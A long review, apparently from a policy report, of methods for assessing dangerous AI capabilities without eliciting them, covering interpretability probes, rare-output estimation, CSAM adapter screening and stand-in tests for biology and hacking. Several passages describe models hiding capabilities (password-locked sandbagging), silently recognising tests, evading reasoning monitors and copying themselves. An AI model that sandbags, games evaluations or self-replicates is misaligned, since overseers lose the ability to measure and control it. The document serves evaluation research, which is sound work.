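Naidu and colleagues studied ten tasks, including arithmetic and finding the shortest path through a network. On six of them, the loss barely improved over a wide range of training compute and then fell sharply. The researchers knew the standard method for solving each task, so they could train probes to detect the intermediate results a model would need. They trained each probe on 10,000 examples, tested it on 1,000 new ones and compared it with the same probe on an untrained model.

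In several tasks, the probes found some of these intermediate results before the loss fell. On addition and multiplication problems, for example, the models began to represent carried digits while their answers were still poor. Naidu and colleagues call these "quiet features".

The result is encouraging for forecasting sudden jumps in ability, but the evidence linking the quiet features to the later jump is incomplete. The researchers removed the carried digit from models that had already mastered addition, which shows that the finished models need it, but not that learning it early caused the improvement. Many of the quiet features also became harder to detect after the jump, perhaps because the models had found another way to represent the same information.

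Applying this to a dangerous capability would be much harder. Every step of binary addition is known in advance, so the researchers knew what to look for. Nobody has a comparable list of the intermediate results a language model would need to plan a cyberattack, and different models might use different steps. A probe for one component, such as spotting a flaw in code, could still give an early warning, but a model might have that component for years without being able to carry out the whole attack.

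### Outputs too rare to sample

Some dangerous outputs are too rare to appear in an ordinary test. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs in small transformer models.

In importance sampling, the evaluator looks for the kinds of input that lead to the rare output, tests them more often than they occur in normal use, and then corrects for the difference. If a kind of prompt appears 1,000 times as often in the test, each rare output it produces counts as a thousandth of one.

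The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates how often a model would produce an unwanted output without finding any input that triggers it. In a simple version, an evaluator runs the model on ordinary inputs and records the gap between the unwanted token's score and the highest score. Suppose the gap averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of 2. The unwanted token would score highest only if the gap fell to zero, which is five standard deviations below the average. If the gaps follow a bell curve, this should happen about once in 3.5 million inputs, and the evaluator can estimate that from a few thousand harmless runs.

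The assumption about the bell curve is the weak point. A few thousand ordinary runs show the middle of the distribution well but give almost no information about its far end, where a small difference in shape can change the estimate by a large factor. Wu and Hilton found that both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and that importance sampling was the more accurate. But importance sampling works by finding inputs that produce the unwanted output, which is a drawback for an assessor trying to avoid elicitation.

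Wu and Hilton's experiments concerned a single output token and a precisely defined set of inputs, whereas a harmful answer to a real user may run to hundreds of tokens and take many forms. Jones and colleagues' later method works with realistic queries to much larger models, but the evaluator has to write those queries first. Both groups' methods estimate a model's propensity, not its capability.

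### Turning activations into text

Probes detect only what they were trained to detect, and lenses produce lists of single tokens. Newer tools are designed to describe activations in sentences. One early method, Patchscopes, copies an activation into a different prompt and lets the model continue the text. If the activation came from the words "United Kingdom" and the new prompt asks for the largest city, the model should write "London". This unfamiliar combination can cause the model to make mistakes, so researchers began training language models to answer questions about activations.

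Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic extended this work in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description must carry much of the activation's information. It does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, although the researchers found that they became more informative during training.

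Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. According to a commentary on the method, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, this happened on 26 per cent of the problems in the coding test SWE-bench Verified. If that is right, the method could help evaluators decide how far to trust scores from elicitation.

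The same commentary warns that a description can contain false claims and change with the layer it comes from, so an auditor should look for recurring themes and then confirm them with another method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods.

A more basic problem is that the tool's description may be based only on the prompt. Activations contain much of the information in the text the model has read. If an assessor asks about growing a pathogen, a tool can recover the gist of the question from the activations and produce a plausible description of what a knowledgeable model would be thinking. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found such shortcuts to be severe and common in existing tools. To check for this, an assessor could give the prompt to an ordinary language model and have it predict the tool's description. If the two descriptions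 match, the activations have added no information beyond the prompt.

These tools are becoming more important as written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from trying to explain models completely to safety work that can be useful within about 18 months.

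Some of Anthropic's production monitors now build on tools that translate activations into text. In December 2026, Lindsey judged that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic is developing them mainly to catch misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning. A monitor could do that very well and still give an assessor little idea of what the model could do with a dangerous task it has never attempted.

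## How are image models screened where generating the output is illegal?

An assessor who doubts a probe's result on hacking can check it by giving the model a hacking task. That check isn't available for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) because, as Suriyakumar and colleagues point out, trying to generate it is illegal in the United States and several other jurisdictions, whatever the purpose and whether or not the attempt succeeds. Almost everyone therefore has to rely entirely on methods that avoid elicitation.

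The IWF, a British charity that works to get child sexual abuse material taken offline, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Most of the material comes from open-weight models, according to *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026). Offenders fine-tune these models with LoRA adapters and share the adapters, so a hosting site needs to screen each adapter before other people download it.

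### Who may test

Kale and colleagues set out what different groups may do, mainly under American law:

| Group | May access the material | May train a model on it | May generate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No |
| AI developers and hosting sites | No, with narrow exceptions | No, with narrow exceptions | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

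Only the police may test a model directly, and they may lack the money or the expertise.

The scope of American law is less clear than the table suggests. AEI's *Generative AI and Child Sexual Abuse Material* notes that the federal statute covers "a visual depiction of any kind". But Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that the section prosecutors have used against AI images applies only to material that is also legally obscene, because the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban in 2002. Gullon-Scott (2026) argues in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that British law would not allow the result of one American ruling.

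This uncertainty discourages testing. Mithani (2025) reported in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that no federal rule protected companies or researchers who test their models. Arkansas exempts such testing from its own law, but the exemption doesn't protect testers from federal charges. An engineer at Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection technology, told Mithani that Thorn would do more of this research if it knew which parts were legally risky. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford has proposed a narrow legal exemption for a company's own employees and contractors, which would make it harder for offenders to pose as testers.

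Britain is tightening its law on AI child abuse images while creating an exemption for testing. Making these images is already a crime there. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) adds an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a file designed to create them, with a maximum sentence of five years. The official text marks this offence as not yet in force. According to the UK government's factsheet on the law, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), ministers will be able to permit chosen organisations to hold such files for testing. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The reasoning is that developers can't tell when their safeguards fail unless somebody tests them.

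### From capability to training history

Suriyakumar and colleagues' "Evaluation without Generation" problem starts from what an auditor at a hosting site can lawfully see: the base model and the uploaded adapter, but not the training images or any output. The auditor also has a collection of other adapters already labelled as harmful or harmless. The researchers set three requirements for a screening method:

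- It needs only the adapter and the base model, with no prompts, output or human review.
- It is cheap enough to run on a whole site's uploads, and its record of each adapter is small enough to store.
- It responds to the subject the adapter learned, and not to the training settings or the quirks of a particular picture collection.

The last requirement matters because harmful and harmless adapters can differ in their training settings for reasons unrelated to their content. A detector that relies on those differences will fail when people change the settings they use.

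The researchers also narrowed the auditor's question to whether somebody had trained the adapter directly on images from the forbidden category. This has a definite yes or no answer, while the broader question of whether an adapter gives a model a harmful capability depends partly on how people will use it and on what the site tolerates.

That answer is usually a good guide to capability, since people make adapters to specialise a model, but it doesn't always match what a model can do. Some adapters in the researchers' experiments were trained for only one step, which may have changed very little, and a base model may have a harmful ability without any adapter.

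### Gaussian probing

The models in question are diffusion models, which make a picture by starting with random noise and removing some of it at each step. Suriyakumar and colleagues use this process in a method they call Gaussian probing:

1. Load the adapter into its base model.
2. Draw *m* samples of random noise from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Every adapter gets the same samples.
3. Run the model on each sample for *T* steps without a written prompt, and record the activations at one or more chosen layers.
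4. Average the activations over all steps and samples. For a single layer, the result is Φ = (1/mT) × Σ H, where H is the list of activations at one step for one sample.
5. Give Φ to a simple linear classifier trained on the labelled adapters.

Nobody converts the result into an image. Some related methods adjust the input to make the classifier more accurate. The researchers avoided this because the adjusted input might lead the model towards illegal images, and the adjustment itself might count as intent to produce them.

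Averaging over noise is meant to pick out the weight changes that affect what the model does. If one of a layer's inputs is always close to zero, an adapter could greatly change the weights on that input with little effect on the activations. Φ would then barely change, whereas the input to a classifier that uses the raw weights would change a lot.

The amount of computation depends on the number of samples. With 1,024 samples and 30 steps per sample, each adapter needs 30,720 steps, or about 3 billion for 100,000 adapters. With four samples, each adapter needs only 120 steps.

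### Good scores for the wrong reason

The researchers first tested the method on lawful material. They trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, randomizing the training settings so that a classifier couldn't use them to tell the two groups apart. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL 1.0 and FLUX.1-dev as base models, which range from 860 million to 12 billion parameters. They then compared Gaussian probing with a classifier that used a compressed version of the raw weights.

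Raw weights and Gaussian probing were both almost perfect when the training and test adapters came from the same picture collections. In a harder test, the researchers used one ordinary and one adult collection only for testing. On this test, raw weights did better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, and Gaussian probing did better on SDXL.

The researchers tested what each method detected by training classifiers to tell pairs of image collections apart. A method that responds only to content should easily separate an ordinary collection from an adult one, but should be unable to separate two ordinary ones. Gaussian probing behaved this way on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX. Classifiers trained on raw weights could separate almost any two collections, so the weights also carried information about where the pictures came from.

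This doesn't fully explain why the raw weights scored better. Recognising a familiar collection shouldn't help much with one that was absent from training. Also, on SDXL, Gaussian probing did better even though it too responded partly to the collection.

An experiment with about 1,000 SDXL adapters from CivitAI is more convincing. The adult adapters tended to have higher ranks and learning rates, which suggests larger weight changes. A classifier given only the size of the change in each layer did about as well as one given the raw weights. When the researchers removed the size differences from the test files, the raw-weight classifier's AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.924 to 0.943. The raw-weight classifier had partly learned how people on CivitAI train adult adapters.

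### Results on real abuse adapters

Suriyakumar and colleagues then tested the methods on adapters that offenders had made. Authorised organisations held these files, and the researchers never possessed them or any abuse images. The classifier had to sort adapters into ordinary, adult and abuse categories. The ordinary and adult adapters came from CivitAI.

| Base model | Abuse adapters | Noise samples per adapter | Abuse adapters identified by Gaussian probing |
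|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 512 | all |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 512 | all |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 4 | all |

Classifiers using raw weights were much worse at identifying the abuse adapters, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87. Raw weights give the classifier far more numbers to fit, which is a serious problem with so few examples.

Catching every abuse adapter is an excellent result, but the samples are small. A detector that misses 15 per cent of such adapters would still catch all of them in a sample of 18 about one time in twenty, and one that misses 4 per cent would do so in a sample of 74 about as often.

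The abuse adapters also came from a different source than the others. If a few people made most of them, the detector might partly be detecting those people's habits. Outsiders can't check this because the researchers withheld all details of where the files came from, to avoid helping anyone find them. The researchers describe the result as evidence that the groups are separable under current conditions, not as a claim of near-perfect detection in use.

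Gaussian probing wrongly labelled under 1 per cent of ordinary adapters as abuse adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, but 4.21 per cent on FLUX. It also flagged roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the adult adapters. Some of those flags may be correct, since an uploader may have included illegal images in the training data. The researchers recommend a closer look, but they can't generate images to check.

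### A detector that never runs the model

Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, describe a method from the AI Security Institute that uses only the adapter file. They keep one direction from each weight change and discard its size. In the simplest case, an adapter's change to a weight matrix has the form

ΔW = γ × w × aᵀ

where *a* determines which inputs activate the change, *w* is what the adapter adds to the layer's output, and γ is the strength. If γ is 1, *w* is (3, 4) and *a* is (1, 2), then ΔW has rows (3, 6) and (4, 8). The input (1, 1) produces (9, 12), and any other input also produces a multiple of (3, 4). The leading left singular vector of ΔW is (0.6, 0.8), which is *w* scaled to length 1. Doubling the strength wouldn't change it.

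Real adapters are messier, but their strongest direction should still reflect what they learned to depict. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers take this direction from each of 16 matrices and join the results into a list of 12,480 numbers for a simple classifier, using arithmetic that an ordinary processor can do.

The researchers trained no harmful adapters. The main collection contains 957 harmless ones in seven categories, including birds, scenes and textures. The category most relevant to abuse material has 300 adapters trained on ordinary synthetic faces that look like those of adults, youths or children. Apparent age is a lawful substitute for part of what a real detector would have to recognise.

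The classifier identified the seven categories with an average AUROC of 0.976 and scored 0.993 on the separate task of distinguishing the three age groups. It couldn't recover the training settings, which suggests that it was responding to the subject.

The scores still depended on the source of the pictures. Africa and colleagues had bird adapters from two collections. A bird detector scored 0.957 when it trained on both, but only 0.77 or 0.85 when it trained on one and was tested on the other. Those scores are well above chance, so the detector had learned something about birds. The drop suggests scores would also fall on real uploads, which come from many sources.

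The researchers compared their method with their own version of Gaussian probing:

| Task | AUROC from weights | AUROC from Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent age | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Animal genus | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| All seven categories | 0.976 | 0.986 |

Their version of Gaussian probing used a single layer, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues got better results by combining several, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to the method. Using the two methods together raised the score on the seven categories to between 0.993 and 0.995.

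Africa and colleagues also checked that the age detector wouldn't confidently assign an age to everything. They gave it 627 adapters trained on things like birds and landscapes, and it never put more than 70 per cent probability on any age group. When they trained adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, the detector's estimate rose steadily with the share of child faces, although it had seen no mixtures in training. It could also partly identify an age group that an adapter showed only in response to a hidden trigger (AUROC 0.83).

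However, no one has tested the method on a real abuse adapter. An age detector should flag any adapter specialised in depicting children, including one for illustrating children's books. A working screen would therefore also have to detect sexual content, perhaps with a second detector trained on lawful adult adapters. Both detectors would have to work on an adapter that combines the two kinds of content, and Africa and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't guarantee this. They also found two moderately effective ways to evade the detector and withheld the details.

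### What uploaders declare

A site could instead try reading the metadata that comes with adapters. Africa and colleagues examined 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting site and found that the metadata's quality depended mostly on the training software. One program, used for 21 per cent of the adapters, records detailed settings and information about the training pictures. Another, used for 45 per cent, records little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word.

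The researchers also searched the 13,224 adapters with detailed records for signs of hidden behaviour, and only 22 showed the full pattern they were looking for. This suggests that obvious backdoors are rare among adapters with detailed records, but most adapters don't have such records, and uploaders can write what they like in the description. Metadata can help a site decide which files to examine first, but it can't show that a file is free of hidden behaviour.

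### Flags that nobody can check

On a hosting site with 100 harmful adapters among 100,000 files, as in the earlier example, false alarms would far outnumber correct flags. A detector that catches 95 of the harmful adapters with a false positive rate of 1 per cent would also flag 999 harmless ones. At 4.21 per cent, the rate Gaussian probing had for ordinary adapters on FLUX, it would flag about 4,200 harmless ones.

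The detector is still useful because it reduces the number of files to check from 100,000 to 1,094. With most dangerous capabilities, the site could then test the flagged files by running them. Here it can only look at indirect evidence, such as the description and sample pictures, compare the files with lists of known abuse models, or refer them to the authorities. Kale and colleagues note that exact matching against such lists fails after even a minor modification to a file.

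A second detector could help if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first but unrelated errors, both detectors would flag about 90 harmful and 10 harmless adapters, so 90 per cent of their shared flags would be correct. If it repeated half of the first detector's false alarms, both would flag about 500 harmless adapters, and only 15 per cent of their shared flags would be correct. The gain from combining weights with Gaussian probing suggests that the two methods' errors differ somewhat, but nobody has tested the pair on real abuse adapters.

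Automatic removal would take down 999 lawful files to stop 95 harmful ones. Some sites might accept that for material this serious, since it would affect only 1 per cent of lawful uploads. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that automated filtering without clear policies and human oversight could drift towards censorship. As a compromise, sites could delay publishing flagged files until someone has reviewed them. In Britain, an authorised tester might eventually be able to resolve the hardest cases.

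The new British offence also gives internet services a reason to act on good evidence. A service that stores such a file for a user commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it knows. The Act doesn't specify how certain a service must be before it "knows", but a flag with a one-in-twelve chance of being right probably isn't enough.

### From image adapters to language models

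Parts of this approach could work for language-model adapters. Someone could train harmless adapters on various scientific subjects and build a detector that picks out the ones specialised in microbiology. Africa and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces inside a model, and weight-based detectors have found simple backdoors in language-model adapters. Gaussian probing would need more changes, because noise is the normal starting point for a diffusion model but not for a language model.

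A dangerous skill is harder to detect when it comes from broad training. A language model might learn biology from textbooks, laboratory technique from published methods and troubleshooting from forums. No single file or subject then contains the dangerous ability, so an auditor who checks only for training on a forbidden category will find nothing.

Image models can combine what they learn in the same way. Kale and colleagues trained diffusion models on pictures of people with blonde hair and separate pictures of people wearing glasses. The models could then depict blonde people wearing glasses without having seen an example. A related experiment, which Mithani also describes, removed about 94 per cent of the pictures of children from a model's training data, and the model could still depict a child wearing glasses. A base model might therefore be able to produce illegal images even if its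 training data contained none, and screening its adapters wouldn't reveal this.

Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether anyone can judge a pretrained model without generating output. For each base model, their labelled adapters all changed the same weights. Pretrained language models, however, differ in size, architecture and data, and few have been thoroughly tested for any given dangerous skill.

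For hacking and biology, assessors can at least test models lawfully, both to train a detector and to find its mistakes. A site that flagged 1,000 language-model adapters as specialised in pathogens could test a random sample of 50 in containment to see how many were flagged correctly.

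## Can harmless test tasks stand in for dangerous ones?

An assessor can often learn something about a language model's skill at hacking or biology from a harmless stand-in task, much as apparent age stood in for part of what an abuse-image detector must recognise. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), developers generally work out how a model could cause harm, design stand-in tasks to estimate its ability to do so, and try to get the model to succeed at them. If it succeeds, they take precautions, such as delaying the release. If it fails, they infer that it probably lacks the dangerous capability.

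### A test of hazardous knowledge

One widely used stand-in is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse to answer them. O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions to measure the effect of filtering training data. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that a direct test would pair realistic dangerous requests with expert answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could help attackers.

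Their toolkit can also get an answer from a model that would refuse the question. It runs a single forward pass and reads the probability that the response would begin with each of the letters A, B, C and D, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Suppose the model would begin a refusal with probability 0.90, and gives A 0.01, B 0.06, C 0.02 and D 0.01. The toolkit still records B, the most probable of the four letters, as the answer.

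The method avoids refusals, but a model could still deliberately hide its capabilities. For example, a password-locked model like those Greenblatt and colleagues built could give a wrong letter the highest probability. Because the method reads only the first letter, the model also can't reason in writing, so one that needs to work through a problem may score lower than it would in ordinary use.

Dombrowski and colleagues estimate what an attacker could get from a model by multiplying its accuracy by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. A model with 70 per cent accuracy that complies with 10 per cent of these requests scores 0.07. If someone removes its safeguards and compliance rises to 90 per cent, the score rises to 0.63. The difference, 0.56, is the "safety gap". In the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, larger models had wider gaps.

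Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives a rough measure. A model that guesses at random has an accuracy of 25 per cent, so it would score 0.25 if it complied with every request, even though it couldn't help anyone. Also, only the accuracy test is harmless. To measure compliance, the toolkit asks the model 1,111 dangerous questions and has it respond.

Evaluators should also assess what a model knows separately from whether it refuses. A model that has dangerous knowledge but refuses to share it needs strong protection against theft and jailbreaks, while one that lacks the knowledge may be safe to release even if it complies. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test models both with and without safeguards, and finds that they rarely reported both results.

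### Necessary and sufficient tasks

Barnett and Thiergart point out that failing a harmless test task is strong evidence of safety only if a model would need to be able to do that task to do the dangerous one. For example, a model that can't write a simple program almost certainly can't write a complicated one with a hidden backdoor. But nearly every current model can write simple programs, so passing that test is no reason for concern.

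Passing a harmless stand-in task is alarming only if a model that can do it could probably do the dangerous task too. For example, a model that breaks into an accurate copy of a company's network while defenders try to stop it could probably break into the real one.

Few stand-ins meet either condition perfectly. Suppose an assessor starts with a 30 per cent belief that a model has a dangerous capability, and then sees the result of one of these three tests. The pass rates are invented:

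| Stand-in | Pass rate of models with the capability | Pass rate of models without it | Belief after a fail | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly necessary | 95% | 60% | 5% | 40% |
| Nearly sufficient | 40% | 2% | 21% | 90% |
| Too easy | 99% | 99% | 30% | 30% |

The first test is useful for ruling out the capability, and the second for confirming it. The third provides no evidence either way, because models with the capability pass it as often as models without it.

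A harmless test can miss a dangerous capability if a model can do the dangerous task without the skill being tested. WMDP tests what a model remembers, but O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A low WMDP score is therefore less reassuring if an attacker can give the model a search engine. Similarly, a test of finding new software flaws would miss a model that breaks in with a leaked password. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used leaked credentials as part of their attack.

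Barnett and Thiergart think assessors might be able to justify using harmless test tasks to assess the risk of human misuse, if they understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify using such tasks to assess the risk from an AI system acting on its own, because the system might cause harm by a route that no human would take and that doesn't require the tested skill.

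Sufficiency has a different drawback, which is that a stand-in becomes more dangerous the more closely it resembles the dangerous task. An attack that works on an accurate copy of a network will probably work on the original, so the assessor still has a working attack to keep secure.

### When models beat the experts

Developers used to treat expert performance as a rough dividing line. If a model knew less biology than a specialist, they could argue that it was unlikely to add much risk. Most tests no longer support that argument.

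UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives an expert baseline of 38 per cent on the institute's private biology questions. The best models scored up to 60 per cent higher in relative terms, or about 61 per cent. On questions about fixing failed experiments, the most advanced models scored almost 90 per cent higher than the experts.

The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to practical work than WMDP is. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes it as 322 multiple-choice questions developed with 57 expert virologists. According to METR (2026), in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. METR concludes that biology benchmarks alone can no longer rule out a serious risk.

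These tests were most useful when models failed them. Now that models pass, the scores mainly show that models meet a necessary condition for the dangerous capability. UK AISI considers knowledge far from enough to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give. When most models score close to the maximum, a test also does little to distinguish a new model from its predecessor.

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how well a knowledge score predicts the rest of what an attacker would need. They tested 12 commercial models in chemistry and biology, and found that knowledge had risen within every model family over 41 months of releases. They also measured how well each model resisted repeated attempts to misuse it, and how usable its instructions were when it complied. The correlations among the three measures ranged from 0.326 to 0.557. These figures are imprecise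 because the sample was only 12 models, but they don't support using a knowledge score as a substitute for the other two measures. The study also had to elicit hazardous answers from the models, which stand-in tests are meant to avoid.

Harder tests can restore some of the lost information. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI built them partly because tests that use charts and images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of real laboratory work. But a new test may not stay hard for long. METR notes that models seem to beat most benchmarks within months.

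### From a written plan to laboratory work

Question sets test a model without the person who would use it. Studies that include people usually compare a group that has access to AI with a group that has only the internet. The difference in performance between the groups is called uplift.

In an early test of this kind by OpenAI, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy modestly, by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale for experts and 0.25 points for students.

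UK AISI later found a much larger effect when it asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.8 to 7.9). To assess AI-written protocols, the institute uses a 10-point scale on which a score below five means an essential component is missing. It has also tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check the scores.

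Multiplying the odds by 4.7 multiplies the chance by less than 4.7, and by how much depends on the starting rate. If 20 per cent of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, 54 per cent would do so with AI. If only 2 per cent did, the figure with AI would be 9 per cent. In either case, the result is about writing a plan, and a feasible plan is necessary but far from sufficient.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of how language models affect novices' laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. Over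 eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

The five tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute for a dangerous one. Staff gave the participants goals but no instructions, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent).

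The models did seem to help with parts of the work. On the first core task, growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the share of participants who reached a step was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

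"No significant difference" can mean that the models made no difference or that the trial was too small to detect one. Forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group to finish. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend an equivalence test for such cases. Researchers choose the smallest effect that would worry them and check whether the data rule it out. On the trial's main outcome, the completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is good evidence against a fivefold increase, the paper's example of a worrying effect, but it doesn't rule out a doubling.

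### Why the novices failed

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares the protocol study with the laboratory trial and notes that the protocol study measured writing, not production. The studies also used different people, models and measures of success, so the difference in their results doesn't show how much of the difficulty lies in the physical work.

One explanation is tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, which suggests they needed to see the techniques. If tacit knowledge were the main barrier, better written advice would help little, and knowledge tests would greatly overstate the risk.

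But Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many participants had gone wrong before the physical work began. One core task began with choosing materials, which required only analysis on a computer. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original study counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Many of those 56 also requested incorrect materials. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had ended up with a plan that could have worked.

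Twelve people in the AI group completed that task. They were 21 per cent of the group's 56 members but 41 per cent of the 29 who started with a workable plan, so the physical work may have been a smaller obstacle than it appeared. Those 29 were perhaps more careful or more able than the rest, so 41 per cent may be too high an estimate for the others. Still, if all 56 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 23 would have finished instead of 12.

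The models themselves had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the models available in December 2026.

*ABC-Bench* (2026) describes another way to get around a lack of laboratory skill, which is to have a language model write the control scripts for a laboratory robot. All three real experiments worked, but a method that works only half the time would succeed in all three one time in eight, so the true success rate is uncertain. The scripts had done worse in simulation, probably because the model didn't always check its work there. In the real experiments, the researchers returned error messages to the model until the script ran. The harmless simulation had understated what the model could do with ordinary feedback.

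Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. Robots are one reason to take this warning seriously, though someone would still need access to one and to the right materials.

People can also limit performance when the work is entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. A trial with novices therefore measures the model and its user together, and scores could rise as people get better at using AI, even if the model stays the same.

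Evidence is mixed on whether practice with a model helps novices succeed. UK AISI reports that novices in its laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with the model. Hong and colleagues found no such link on the task of growing cells. Neither comparison can establish whether practice helps, because participants chose how much to use the model, and the most determined may have used it differently from the rest.

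All of this concerns novices. A trial with experts would be more difficult to run because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. But an expert with a laboratory already has much of what a novice lacks, so a model that barely helps novices could still be dangerous when used by an expert.

### Simulated networks

Stand-ins for hacking can come much closer to the real task. A cyber range, such as The Last Ones, is a simulated network, sometimes with flags that mark the model's progress. Many of the commands a model uses there would also work on a real network, and no physical work remains after the model has run them.

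UK AISI's 2025 results from one range cover the first three of nine flags. Models found the easiest of the three increasingly often, but their success rates on the other two remained low. Those results are now out of date. In a later comparison on The Last Ones, another of the institute's ranges, the newest model completed most of the steps.

A cyber range without defenders can overstate what a model could do to a real target. If an attack has nine steps and the model succeeds at each one 95 per cent of the time, it will complete the whole attack 63 per cent of the time. If real defenders also had a 10 per cent chance of catching it at each step, that would fall to 24 per cent. The range would give only the 63 per cent figure, and it wouldn't penalise a model for actions that would set off alarms in a real company.

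The same range can also understate the danger. It may have no employees to deceive, no old leaked passwords and no internet access. A model that fails on the range might succeed against a real company by using one of these.

Adding real-world features to a test makes it more realistic but harder to contain, as AISI found when it gave its agents internet access. CSIS argues that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce real networks or advanced laboratories, and that evaluators shouldn't try to make them do so after the recent containment failures. It wants evaluators to state what their tests leave out instead of presenting a score as a complete measure of risk.

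The same difficulty arises with tests of whether a model could copy itself to new computers without permission. UK AISI uses simplified versions of the steps involved, such as passing identity checks and buying computing time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time by the summer of 2025. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping them running. A model's failure at these later steps is reassuring only if it has to follow the sequence the designers had in mind. Barnett and Thiergart's objection applies here, since an AI system acting on its own might find another route.

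### Checking a stand-in

Assessors usually choose stand-ins by expert judgement. Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing that judgement on other harmless tasks. Researchers would describe each task along several dimensions, calculate how similar the tasks are, and check whether people's performance on the stand-in predicts their performance on similar tasks. A stand-in would count as evidence about the dangerous task only if it passed this check.

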